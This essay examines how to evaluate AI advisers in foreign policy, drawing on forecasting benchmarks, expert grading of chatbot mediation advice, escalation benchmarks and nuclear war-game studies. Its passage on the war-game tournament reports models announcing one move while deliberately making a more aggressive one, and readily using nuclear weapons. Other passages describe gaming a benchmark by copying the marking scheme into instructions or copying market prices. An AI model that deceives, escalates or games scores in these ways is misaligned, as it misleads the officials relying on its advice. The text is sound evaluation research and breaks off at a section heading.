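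while chance makes the lead on a single question vary with a standard deviation of 0.08. The average lead becomes twice its own standard error only after (2 × 0.08 / 0.01)² = 256 questions. Superforecasters answered 95 questions a year on average, so a person would need nearly three years to build a record that long. An AI system can answer all 256 in an afternoon. It still has to wait for the outcomes, and if half of the questions depend on the same war, the record contains far fewer than 256 independent tests.

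An AI adviser may change much more from one year to the next than a human superforecaster does, because its developer can replace the underlying model within months, and a ministry can change its instructions or the documents it searches. Its record applies to one particular combination of model, instructions and documents, much as a pooled forecast's record applies to a particular crowd and the formula used to combine its forecasts. Any correction for excessive caution would also have to be based on that system's own forecasts.

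The history of the 30% claim shows why the comparison needs careful design. An AI system and a group of human analysts should answer the same questions on the same days. The organisers should combine each side's answers by the same method, chosen before they see any results. They should also enter an algorithm that predicts no change, since that algorithm has beaten many humans.

Agencies have had most of this advice for years. *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the American intelligence community sponsored crowd forecasting from 2010 to 2020 but struggled to work it into its analysis. One obstacle is that many analysts dislike putting numbers on their judgments. An AI adviser will produce a number whenever asked, but its users would still have to record it and check it against what happened. Mandel and Barnes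 found that intelligence organisations seldom do this.

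## The case for judging the advice itself

Suppose ministers in the warning case do everything that supporters of scoring ask, testing several AI systems on hundreds of questions, waiting for the outcomes and choosing the system with the best Brier score. An official asks it about a public warning, and it puts the chance of attack at 40% after silence and 20% after a warning. Both figures could be right and the advice still poor if the best course was a private message through a third country and nobody had thought of it.

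Suppose an attack would do 100 units of harm and a public warning would do 5. The risk of attack is 40% if the government stays silent and 20% if it issues the warning, so the expected loss is 40 from silence and 25 from a warning. An accurate adviser that considers only these two options reduces the expected loss by 15 compared with silence. Now suppose a private message would cut the risk to 15% and do 1 unit of harm, for an expected loss of 16. A second adviser thinks of the message but overstates every risk by ten percentage points. It forecasts a risk of 50% after silence, 30% after a warning and 25% after a message, so ministers calculate expected losses of 50, 35 and 26. They send the message, and their true expected loss is 16, which is 9 lower than if they had followed the accurate adviser. Yet each of the second adviser's forecasts would score 0.01 worse on average, so it would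 rank lower on its track record.

### What a good forecaster can miss

The Cuban missile crisis shows the same thing with higher stakes. Kennedy's advisers spent much of the first day discussing air strikes. A reliable forecast of how Moscow would respond to one would have helped. But somebody also had to suggest the naval blockade that Kennedy chose, and somebody had to see that the American missiles in Turkey could be part of a bargain.

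Isaiah Berlin, from whom Tetlock took his foxes and hedgehogs, argued in the essay *On Political Judgment* that wise statesmen have a feel for what is particular about a situation, which no general theory can supply. That feel should improve forecasts to some extent, since an adviser who understands the neighbour's leader should be better at predicting whether he will attack. But ministers also want to know what he would accept in return for pulling back, and how he could do it without humiliation. Those questions depend on offers the government may never make, so most of the answers would never be scored.

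Practitioners often put most weight on knowing what to ask. Mark Freeman, who founded the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), a non-governmental organisation that works on negotiation and peace processes, complains in IFIT's *From Prompt to Peace* (2025) that AI systems start "jumping straight to detailed solutions without asking basic questions", which he thinks a human mediator would find unthinkable. In February 2026, faculty at the US Army War College gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the college's oral examination, a 90-minute test that its students take after their core classes. All four passed, according to the college's publication War Room. Boyce et al. (2026), who describe the experiment, nevertheless suggest that asking the right questions may matter more than producing the right answers. If so, forecasting tournaments miss the more important skill, because the organisers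 set all the questions.

Supporters of scoring can fairly answer that good ideas depend on forecasts too. If the chance of attack after a private message were really 45%, the second adviser's suggestion would give the government an expected loss of 46, compared with 25 from a public warning. An inventive adviser that badly misjudges consequences may therefore do more harm than an unimaginative one.

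### Joining forecasts to scenarios

J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed a middle position in their *Foreign Affairs* article *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). Planners have long written scenarios, stories about how the future might unfold, to make officials take unfamiliar possibilities seriously. Scenarios don't come with odds. Forecasting tournaments supply them, but only for the questions somebody has chosen. Scoblic and Tetlock suggest writing the scenarios first and then drawing from each a cluster of questions that forecasters can answer and that events will later settle. The answers would give early signs of which scenario is unfolding.

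In the warning case there might be two scenarios: the neighbour is preparing to attack, or it is bluffing to win concessions. Suppose the adviser thinks there is a 30% chance that it is preparing to attack. One useful question is whether the neighbour will move field hospitals to the border within two weeks. Suppose it would do so 60% of the time if it meant to attack and 10% of the time if it were bluffing. If the hospitals appear, the chance that an attack is coming becomes

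(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%

and if they don't, it falls to 0.12 / 0.75 = 16%. The question also produces a score while there is still time to act on it.

The method connects imagined scenarios to evidence better than either tradition does alone, but somebody still has to judge whether the scenarios were the right ones. A third scenario, in which the neighbour's generals are acting without their president's approval, might call for quite different advice, but forecasters would answer no questions about it if nobody wrote it down. To find out whether an AI adviser would have thought of it, we have to examine its advice.

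### Grading by experts

IFIT has judged chatbots' advice directly, using a marking scheme. In *AI on the Frontline*, Bussemaker and Freeman (2025) put three requests for advice to the free versions of six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral. IFIT wrote the requests with specialists on each country. The requests came from a Jesuit priest in the Mexican state of Michoacán who wanted to open a quiet dialogue with a drug cartel, a schoolteacher and activist in Darfur, and a Kurdish moderate in Aleppo.

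The graders judged only each chatbot's first reply, which averaged 638 words. They scored it on ten dimensions, giving 10 points for a "strong yes", 5 for a "yes", 0 for a "no" and −5 for a "strong no". A reply that earned a "yes" on every dimension would get 50 out of 100, which IFIT treats as the pass mark. The table shows the average score for each dimension and the results of a second test that IFIT ran a month later.

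| What the graders looked for | June 2025, three conflicts | July 2025, with added instructions, two conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the facts before advising | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| Checks who the user is and what they want | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Puts results ahead of ideology | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Raises alternatives to negotiation | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Admits trade-offs | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| Discloses risks | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| Encourages seeing the other side's view | 4.3 | 4.1 |
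| Puts local leadership and knowledge first | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Suggests supporting measures, such as legal incentives | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Plans in stages | 1.9 | 4.4 |

The overall average in June was 26.7, and no chatbot passed. Almost none asked anything before giving advice. One told the user in Aleppo to "stay visible, organised, and persistent" without mentioning that being visible there could get someone killed. No forecasting record would have exposed that serious failure, so the study is good evidence that examining advice directly can reveal faults that forecasting scores don't show.

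The grades are harder to interpret as a measure of quality. In this test, a right answer is one that follows the practices IFIT recommends. For the July test, described in *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities*, Bussemaker and Freeman (2025) began each request with a paragraph of instructions based on the marking scheme. The average score on Mexico and Syria, the two conflicts that both tests covered, rose from about 28 to about 43. ChatGPT passed comfortably and DeepSeek narrowly. The chatbots can evidently behave more like careful mediators when told to, but this also means a developer could raise the score by copying the marking scheme into the system's standing instructions, without improving its understanding of any conflict.

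The July test also showed a flaw in grading a single reply. Claude's answer on Mexico and Gemini's on Syria asked questions first, as a mediator would, and lost points on most of the other dimensions because they hadn't yet given any advice. A reply containing only excellent questions might get full marks on the top two rows of the table and nothing on the other eight, for a score of 20.

IFIT removed the chatbots' names and shuffled the replies before grading them. Five staff members scored each reply independently, and a second team of five reviewed those with mixed or borderline scores. IFIT had considered using language models as graders, but they were far too generous in trials. The published method and results don't include figures for how often the graders agreed, although the need for a second team suggests that they sometimes didn't. Longer replies tended to score better in June,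 when Gemini and Grok always wrote the most and came first and second.

In August 2026 IFIT gave the same six chatbots the same three requests again and reported the results in *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026).

| Chatbot | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 47.0 |
| Claude | 22.3 | 42.0 |
| Grok | 32.1 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemini | 37.8 | 30.6 |
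| Mistral | 23.3 | 30.2 |
| Average | 26.7 | 37.1 |

No model reached 50. The average rose by about ten points, a smaller gain than one paragraph of instructions had produced the year before. Gemini dropped from first place to fifth, but this is hard to interpret because three replies are a small sample. In the July 2025 test, Grok scored 63.5 on Mexico and 15.7 on Syria. IFIT had also published its requests and marking scheme in 2025, so some of the newer models may have been trained on them.

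Nobody has checked these grades against real outcomes, and this design doesn't allow it, because no priest or teacher acted on the replies. Advice that asks questions and discloses risks plausibly leads to fewer deaths than advice that doesn't, and mediators' experience supports this. But the claim that a chatbot scoring 47 would help a peace process more than one scoring 30 is a prediction, and IFIT has not tested it.

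The people in IFIT's scenarios are also private citizens in danger, not ministers. A foreign ministry would want its adviser to ask questions and admit trade-offs, but it would need its own marking scheme because it might care much less about local leadership and much more about allies, law and military capability.

### Which options the models prefer

The multiple-choice benchmark from CSIS and Scale AI measures a model's leanings, much as a questionnaire might measure a new diplomat's, and does not use expert grades. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) say in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* that it has no right answers, because what counts as correct in foreign policy often depends on an institution's goals.

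Scale AI's postdoctoral researchers and advanced doctoral students created and reviewed the scenarios. In one, a country declares a border treaty void, calling it unequal, while its neighbour regards the matter as settled. The model must advise the first country either to accept the old border or to quickly send troops to occupy the disputed area, which holds important natural resources. For each scenario, at least two people who hadn't written it checked that the wording didn't push models towards one answer.

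Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model recommended escalation most often, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were among the most restrained. When the only options were to use force or not, the three more hawkish models recommended force for the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. The pattern held in the scenarios that all five countries shared. CSIS's summary for policymakers, *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, adds France to the countries that received more aggressive advice and attributes the difference to the models' training text.

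Those results would worry a British minister, but they don't prove that the advice was wrong. A country with a strong navy and many allies can sometimes make threats that a more isolated country can't. The models may also have been trained on more text about American and British military action than about Chinese restraint. Choosing between those explanations would require knowing the best advice for each country. The researchers suggest giving the scenarios to human diplomats but didn't do so, and without that comparison nobody can say whether 50% is high.

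The list of options also changed the answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro looked hawkish when it had to choose between force and no force. When the researchers added a middle option, such as threatening force, it usually chose that instead. Real officials don't choose from a fixed list. An adviser that tends to pick the middle option would give ministers different advice depending on which options the person drafting the question had included.

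Jensen and colleagues want each institution to test models against its own doctrine and adjust them before use. The test would then have right answers, at least by the institution's own standards. But the adjustment would also train the models out of advising ministers that their doctrine is mistaken, and getting that advice is one of the main reasons to ask an outside adviser.

The researchers tested the commercial models in December 2024. A later version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026), adds DeepSeek V3, which was also more escalatory than Claude and GPT-4o. Both versions cover only models from 2024, so a ministry choosing an adviser now would have to run the test again. The researchers have kept most of the scenarios private so that new models can't be trained on them.

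### Models in war games

A war game tests more than a questionnaire does, because a model's choices affect the situation it faces next. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in a tournament of 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number between −95 and 1,000, which he didn't show the models. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model that it was an accident.

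The design is unusually helpful here because it produces records of both forecasts and decisions for the same system. The forecast error in the table is the average distance between the predicted and actual moves on Payne's scale. The wins exclude games in which a model played a copy of itself.

| Model | Average forecast error | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further |
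|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

GPT-5.2 forecast almost as accurately as Claude but lost every game that had no deadline. When its forecasts were wrong, they usually overestimated its opponents' restraint. It also noticed that Claude often went further than it had announced, but attributed this to poor self-control, although Claude's notes showed that it was deliberate. As a deadline approached, GPT-5.2 became far more willing to escalate. It used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17% of those without one, and won most of the deadline games.

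Claude's forecasts were good on average but failed when accuracy mattered most. In one 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. A ministry that chose its adviser by average error alone would have picked Claude and, in that game, been badly surprised.

This suggests that forecasting skill doesn't always go with good decisions, though the evidence comes from three models and a handful of games. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the scenarios' other features. Since the games' rules replaced graders, the equivalent of checking whether graders agree would be to replay the same games many times and see whether the same model won. Duffy, Paech and colleagues built software that lets any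 language model play the negotiation board game Diplomacy. Their paper, *Democratizing Diplomacy*, lists wide variation between matches among the reasons the game had been so hard to use for research.

The larger difficulty is that Payne's tournament treats the winning answer as the right one. Every game had a winner, including those that ended in all-out nuclear war. Claude had the best overall record and used tactical nuclear weapons in six games out of seven. The win rate does not include the harm of an attack, L, which can outweigh everything else in the formula for the warning case. None of the models made a concession, even a symbolic one, though eight of the thirty options were concessions. That may reveal something alarming about the models, or it may only be a response to what the game rewarded.

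One result from the tournament bears on the warning case. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side backed down only 25% of the time. But the other side was also a language model, and Payne had briefed the models to play leaders with particular personalities, one of them unpredictable and fond of risk. There have been too few real nuclear crises to check the figure against. Payne himself thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what they know of human reasoning.

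*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students who had taken part in four crisis exercises run by American universities. The exercises covered the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire in the United States, and the models received the same briefings and lists of actions as the students. In the first round the models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time, with Gemini and Claude the closest. In the second round agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Each list had three to six actions, so random choices would have matched the students between 17% and 33% of the time.

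Solopova and colleagues read the fall as a sign that models update their strategies differently from humans, but the instructions they print suggest a simpler explanation. Each group of students played one government and discussed the results of the first round before choosing again. Each model decided for all the governments in both rounds in one answer, so it may have been reacting to events it had to imagine.

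Agreement with students is a weak standard, as the researchers partly acknowledge when they say it measures similarity and not the quality of the strategy. The students weren't diplomats. The paper doesn't report how often two groups of students in the same role made the same choice, so it is hard to say whether 54% is high. No one compared the choices with what the real governments went on to do, or asked whether those governments had chosen well.

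OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. In the student exercises, about a third of its explanations rested mainly on keeping things stable and avoiding escalation. In Payne's deadline games, it used nuclear weapons every time. The rules of the exercises probably account for much of that difference, so a ministry could not rely on either result to predict the model's advice in a real crisis. The ministry would have to test the model on problems close to its own, under several kinds of time pressure.

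### Who scores the graders?

Supporters of scoring reply that expert grading brings back the confident specialist whose judgments nobody checks, whom Tetlock's research discredited. The experts he studied barely beat random guessing, and IFIT's graders are experts whose own judgments have no scored record. If a panel of former ambassadors gives an AI adviser top marks, the ministry learns only that the system sounds right to them.

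The reply is strong, but it proves less than it seems to, because Tetlock tested whether experts could predict events, not whether they could spot that an adviser forgot to ask whether the user was safe. He thought experts were good at posing questions and sketching options, and grading advice takes much the same skills. The reply does oblige graders to show that their marks mean something, and they could do more to show it. They could publish how often they agree before they discuss a case. A ministry could also give them old advisory memos from obscure disputes, with the names and outcomes removed, and check whether the advice they rated highly had worked out better. This would take a great many memos, because luck would affect the results of any one case and the government's choice of which advice to follow would distort the comparison.

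Graders could also turn some of their marks into forecasts. Someone who marks a chatbot down for telling a Kurdish moderate to stay visible believes that visible moderates in Aleppo face a serious risk. They could put a number on that risk and check it against what happens. If graders put a danger at 20% and it turned out to be about that common, an adviser that failed to mention it would have made a demonstrable mistake.

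Other marks can't be converted in this way. One of IFIT's ten dimensions rewards a chatbot for putting results ahead of ideology, for example by getting users to separate their core demands from the rest. The teacher in Darfur wants a civilian government that excludes the army and the paramilitaries. IFIT's graders might reasonably want an adviser to ask how much of that is achievable. The teacher might just as reasonably see that demand as the point of the struggle, and no outcome could show which of them was right.

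## Whether AI has matched superforecasters on ForecastBench

Supporters of scoring would set aside whether AI advice is good and first ask whether AI systems now predict as well as the superforecasters, a question that events can settle. The main evidence is ForecastBench, an ongoing test that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024. In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up. Eight days later Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' work to governments and companies, published a rebuttal. Much of the dispute is about how to compare people who made their forecasts once, in 2024, with AI systems that answer new questions every two weeks.

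### Where the questions come from

ForecastBench uses only questions about the future, so the outcomes can't be in any model's training data. Every two weeks its software draws a new set of questions, currently 500, split evenly between "dataset questions" and "market questions".

The software writes the dataset questions by filling templates with figures from ACLED, a database of conflict and protest, and from Wikipedia, Yahoo Finance and two collections of economic statistics. One question from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average 30 days of the previous year. A forecaster answers each dataset question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. A patient forecaster with the data can do fairly well by checking how often such a figure has risen before.

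Market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, platforms where people bet on events or forecast them. One question from the same round was whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties between 2 June and 30 September 2025. The question about an attack in the warning case would be a market question if one of these platforms carried it. ForecastBench also gives forecasters the platform's probability for the event, taken ten days before the forecasts are due. This section calls that probability the price, although nobody trades on Metaculus.

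A forecaster's overall score is the average of its dataset score and its market score, so the two types count equally.

### The 2024 human round

The human forecasts in the comparison come from July 2024. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how 39 superforecasters spent nine days on 200 questions. Each began alone with 20 questions picked at random. About halfway through, the organisers moved them into a group stage, where they could read one another's reasoning, discuss it and take on more questions. Each question received eight forecasts on average, and the median was treated as the superforecasters' collective forecast. The institute also surveyed 500 members of the public for an hour each and scored their median.

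The models answered the same questions, so the first comparison needed no statistical adjustment. These are Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public's median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the price | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not given the price | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

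Superforecasters outperformed the best model by a statistically significant margin (p < 0.001). The best model of 2024 did about as well as people with little or no forecasting experience, and only when it was given the market price. Giving the models recent news articles didn't improve their scores.

The gap was wider when the models had to judge two events together, such as the chance of both a recession and a record high in the stock market. The superforecasters hadn't answered these combined questions, so Karger and colleagues estimated their score by multiplying their separate probabilities as if the events were unrelated. Even with this crude method, the superforecasters scored 0.076, against 0.130 for GPT-4o, the best model on this set. A ministry would want an adviser that can judge how one event changes the odds of another, and the models of 2024 were poor at it.

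### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The institute has not published a second human round, while new AI systems answer new questions, which may be easier or harder. Raw Brier scores can't be compared across the two. Since 2025 the institute has therefore adjusted each score for difficulty, with a formula that *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets out:

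adjusted Brier score = Brier score − γ + γ̄

γ is the estimated difficulty of the question and γ̄ is the average difficulty across questions. Suppose γ̄ is 0.10. An adviser that scores 0.08 on easy questions, with a γ of 0.06, gets an adjusted score of 0.08 − 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.12. One that scores 0.10 on hard questions, with a γ of 0.14, gets 0.06. The second adviser has a much better adjusted score despite its worse raw score.

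For market questions on the main leaderboard, γ is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. A forecaster's adjusted score on these questions therefore measures how much better or worse it did than the market, regardless of which ones it answered or when.

Dataset questions have no market, so the institute estimates their difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model. The model treats each score as the sum of a forecaster's skill and a question's difficulty, and finds the values that best fit all the scores. It can compare two forecasters who share no questions through other forecasters who answered questions from both sets. If an older AI model scored 0.15 on the superforecasters' questions in 2024 and 0.12 on a set in 2026, and there were no other evidence, the method would treat the 2026 questions as 0.03 easier. A new system that scored 0.10 on them would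 then count as 0.13 on the 2024 scale.

The weak point is the assumption that the older model was equally skilled on both occasions, because its training data ages. If it would have scored 0.10 on the 2026 questions with fresh knowledge, those questions were actually 0.05 easier, and the new system's adjusted score should be 0.15. Using an ageing model as the link therefore makes newer systems look better than they are. The institute guards against this by dropping models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff, but a comparison between 2024 and 2026 then has to go through several linking models, each with its own error.

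The institute tested the method on simulated data, where it knew each forecaster's true skill. The method's ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for a ranking based on plain Brier scores.

### The Brier Index and the two leaderboards

In March 2026 the institute changed the scale on which it publishes results. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the Brier Index:

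Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A higher index is better. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 50. A forecaster with an index of 70 does as well as someone who always gives 70% to events that happen and 30% to events that don't. An index of 70 doesn't mean that 70% of the forecasts were right.

The new index is not strictly proper, although Kučinskas and colleagues originally said it was. On a single question, it reduces to the distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. The Forecasting Research Institute published a correction after a reader pointed this out. The index and the average Brier score still produce the same rankings, because a lower average Brier score always means a higher index. The incentive to exaggerate is also tiny when the average covers hundreds of questions.

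The institute runs two leaderboards that journalists and companies quote. The preliminary leaderboard covers only dataset questions and lists a system once 225 of them have resolved, usually about ten days after the system enters. The tournament leaderboard covers both dataset and prediction-market questions and lists a system after 50 days. Tournament entrants may use search, extra training, several models at once or any other help. A claim that an AI system has beaten the superforecasters on ForecastBench can therefore rest on the preliminary leaderboard alone, which includes no prediction-market questions.

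### From a clear gap to likely parity

As of October 2025, the best model was GPT-4.5, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. *How well can large language models predict the future* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) notes that GPT-4, released two years before GPT-4.5, scored 0.131, so GPT-4.5 was closer to the superforecasters than to GPT-4. The public's median had fallen from second place to 22nd. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and a linear extrapolation of their scores matched the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

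A month later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that its system was already "indistinguishable from superforecasters". The system answered the same questions that the superforecasters had answered in 2024, so the comparison needed no difficulty adjustment. But this was a backtest, run after the outcomes were known, so its result depends on how well the developers kept those outcomes from the model. ForecastBench makes such leakage impossible, but its comparison with superforecasters is indirect.

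The scores that the institute and others took from the leaderboard over the following months look confusing at first.

| Date and questions | Superforecasters | Best AI system |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, all questions | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| April 2026, market questions | 80.3 | 75.8 |
| August 2026, market questions | 75.6 | 76.6 |

In March the Forecasting Research Institute's trend line had moved the projected date of parity back to May 2027, but AI systems reached or came close to parity much earlier. They matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In early July the superforecasters' median still ranked first overall, with an index of 69.3, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a blog post by the AI company Lightning Rod. On 16 July the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

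Cassi AI's system ranked first, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters the results, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast. Cassi's was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute thought important because such questions often need judgment about one-off events. On the preliminary board, 17 entries now ranked above the superforecasters.

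The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August, although they made no new forecasts. As more market questions resolved, γ̄, the average difficulty that the formula adds back, rose by about a third, which lowered everyone's published index. A writer who posts as Dominus (2026) found this in *The Copier Line* by recalculating the scores from the institute's public files. The superforecasters' score was 0.0173 better than the market price in both months.

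The same drift affects how critics described the gap. In April, Good Judgment converted the market scores back to Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059 in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* and said the best AI's error was about 50% larger. With August's average difficulty, the same two records would give about 0.060 and 0.080, making the AI's error a third larger. The gap of 0.020 is meaningful, but the percentage depends on the average difficulty, which changes from month to month.

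### What the p-values show

The announcement gave four p-values, each for the hypothesis that the AI system and the superforecasters were equally accurate: 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. The institute calculates them by bootstrapping, which means resampling the questions many times to see how much the gap between two forecasters depends on which questions came up. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance in the choice of questions would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. All four values are well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the data are consistent with equal accuracy.

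The p-values don't establish that AI has matched superforecasters. A p-value of 0.41 does not mean a 41% chance that the two are equal, and a test on too few questions would fail to distinguish almost any two forecasters. If the superforecasters were ahead of DeepMind's entry, as the ranking earlier that month suggests, its p-value of 0.14 corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 standard errors. The 95% interval runs from 0.9 standard errors in DeepMind's favour to 3.0 in the superforecasters' favour, so the true gap might be zero or nearly three times the observed one. Cassi's interval is more evenly balanced around zero but just as wide.

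A direct test of parity would set in advance a gap too small to matter, say one index point, and check whether the whole interval falls within it. The announcement includes no such test, and the word "likely" in its title is fair. According to the announcement, the intervals overlap a great deal, the ranking could change as more questions resolve, and parity fits the results better than an AI lead does.

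More AI forecasts won't narrow the interval much. By August 2026, some AI entries had forecasts on about 3,000 resolved market questions, while the superforecasters had forecasts on only 57. Those 57 questions make up half of the superforecasters' overall score, and only new human forecasts can reduce the uncertainty that comes from so small a sample.

### The price in the prompt

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute team found that GPT-4.5's market forecasts were mostly copied from the market prices in its prompt. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The model gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. Copying is a good way to score well because markets are quite accurate, but it adds nothing for a reader who can already see the market.

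The July announcement didn't mention the possibility of copying market prices. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment complained that nobody had found out whether the new leaders were forecasting or "aggregating market prices with extra steps". Dominus then did some of that analysis, using 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions.

Under the formula, a forecaster that submitted the market's price on the due date would have a Brier score equal to γ on every question, so its adjusted score would be γ̄, which was 0.0769 in August, and its index would be 72.3. The prices in the prompts were ten days older and a little less accurate. Copying them would have scored 70.9, which Dominus calls the copier line. A system that scored above this line added something of its own or found better information than the prompt contained.

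| Forecaster, market questions | Adjusted Brier score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's own test models, no price | – | 51.5 |
| Institute's own test models, with price | – | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 0.0845 | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 0.0769 | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0596 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 0.0549 | 76.6 |

The top two rows come from an experiment in which the institute runs its standard models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without it. Including the price improved the result in 29 of 30 runs. The models did barely better without the price than if they had answered 50% to every question. When they were given the price, their own reasoning made their forecasts less accurate than the price itself.

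Dominus then tested each of the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. After correcting for multiple tests, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price and none scored significantly better. Dominus describes this as 442 forecasters doing worse than the price they had been shown, but the test used the price on the due date, which was ten days newer and harder to beat. By a simpler count that used the price in the prompt, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard (75%) scored no better than they would have by copying that price.

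Many of these entries are old models or variations on one model, so the figure of 442 is weak evidence about the best systems of 2026. It does show how much of a respectable market score a system can get from the price alone. In April the best AI entry had an index of 75.8, and copying the due-date price would have earned 76.3. Four months later Cassi's system was more than four points above the equivalent score for copying the price, which is evidence against the suspicion that the July leader had merely copied the price from its prompt.

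The superforecasters also saw a market price for each of the 90 market questions in their set, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Being shown a price in 2024 therefore gave the AI systems no unfair advantage, though a system with search may have had a more recent one. Entrants receive the questions a day before the forecasts are due, so they can look up the current price. In one leading anonymous entry, two-thirds of the forecasts were within half a point of a market price. Dominus cautions that this resemblance doesn't show how the system arrived at its forecasts.

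Other tests also suggest that AI systems rely heavily on markets. The *Financial Times* compared an AI system, the markets and the superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI only matched the market, and it wrote in its reasoning about the April 2026 meeting that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 meeting they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. This test covered one system on one subject, and nobody has reported that the system was among the leaders on ForecastBench. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a company preprint from June, reached the conclusion in its title from 25 rounds of the benchmark, but found that the superforecasters did add information.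 It appeared before Cassi's system took the lead.

Cassi and other outside entrants don't publish how well their systems forecast without a market to consult. For a foreign ministry, that figure could matter more than their place on the leaderboard. A public market may well exist on whether one country will invade another this year, but there is very unlikely to be one on whether a neighbouring country's generals would accept a private offer known to only a few people.

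### Many entries and a few winners

If enough systems enter a competition, some will do well by luck. Suppose 20 systems are each truly one index point worse than the superforecasters, and each measured gap has a standard error of one point. Each system then has a 16% chance of appearing level or ahead. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is 97%. The real chance is lower because the systems answer many of the same questions, so their errors are not independent. Still, the best of several hundred entries probably looks somewhat better than it is.

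AI has already matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. By mid-April, after more questions had resolved, three of the four had fallen below them. Good Judgment called the earlier result noise in a small sample, and was probably right about those three.

The institute addresses this with the waiting period. It found that a ranking based on only a few weeks of forecasts was unreliable, so it set a 50-day minimum for the tournament board. Even then, only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions stay there. The 17 entries above the superforecasters in July are stronger evidence than the four in March, but they aren't independent. Three came from one company, Torchcast, and all 17 were measured against the same human score. If the superforecasters were unlucky with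 their dataset questions in 2024, all 17 entries benefited.

Dominus addresses this problem for market questions. About 90 of the 527 entries might have been exactly as good as the market, and about two of those 90 would look significantly better by chance alone. Two entries did look significantly better, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that both results still deserve attention because the institute and Good Judgment had named these two forecasters before the analysis began.

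That defence works for the superforecasters, whom the institute recruited as its human standard before anyone had seen a score. It works less well for Cassi, whose system the institute singled out in July because it was at the top of the leaderboard. Most of the questions that put it there were also in the August analysis, so that analysis doesn't rule out luck. A better check would pick the systems on a fixed date and score them only on questions that came later.

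### A human panel from 2024

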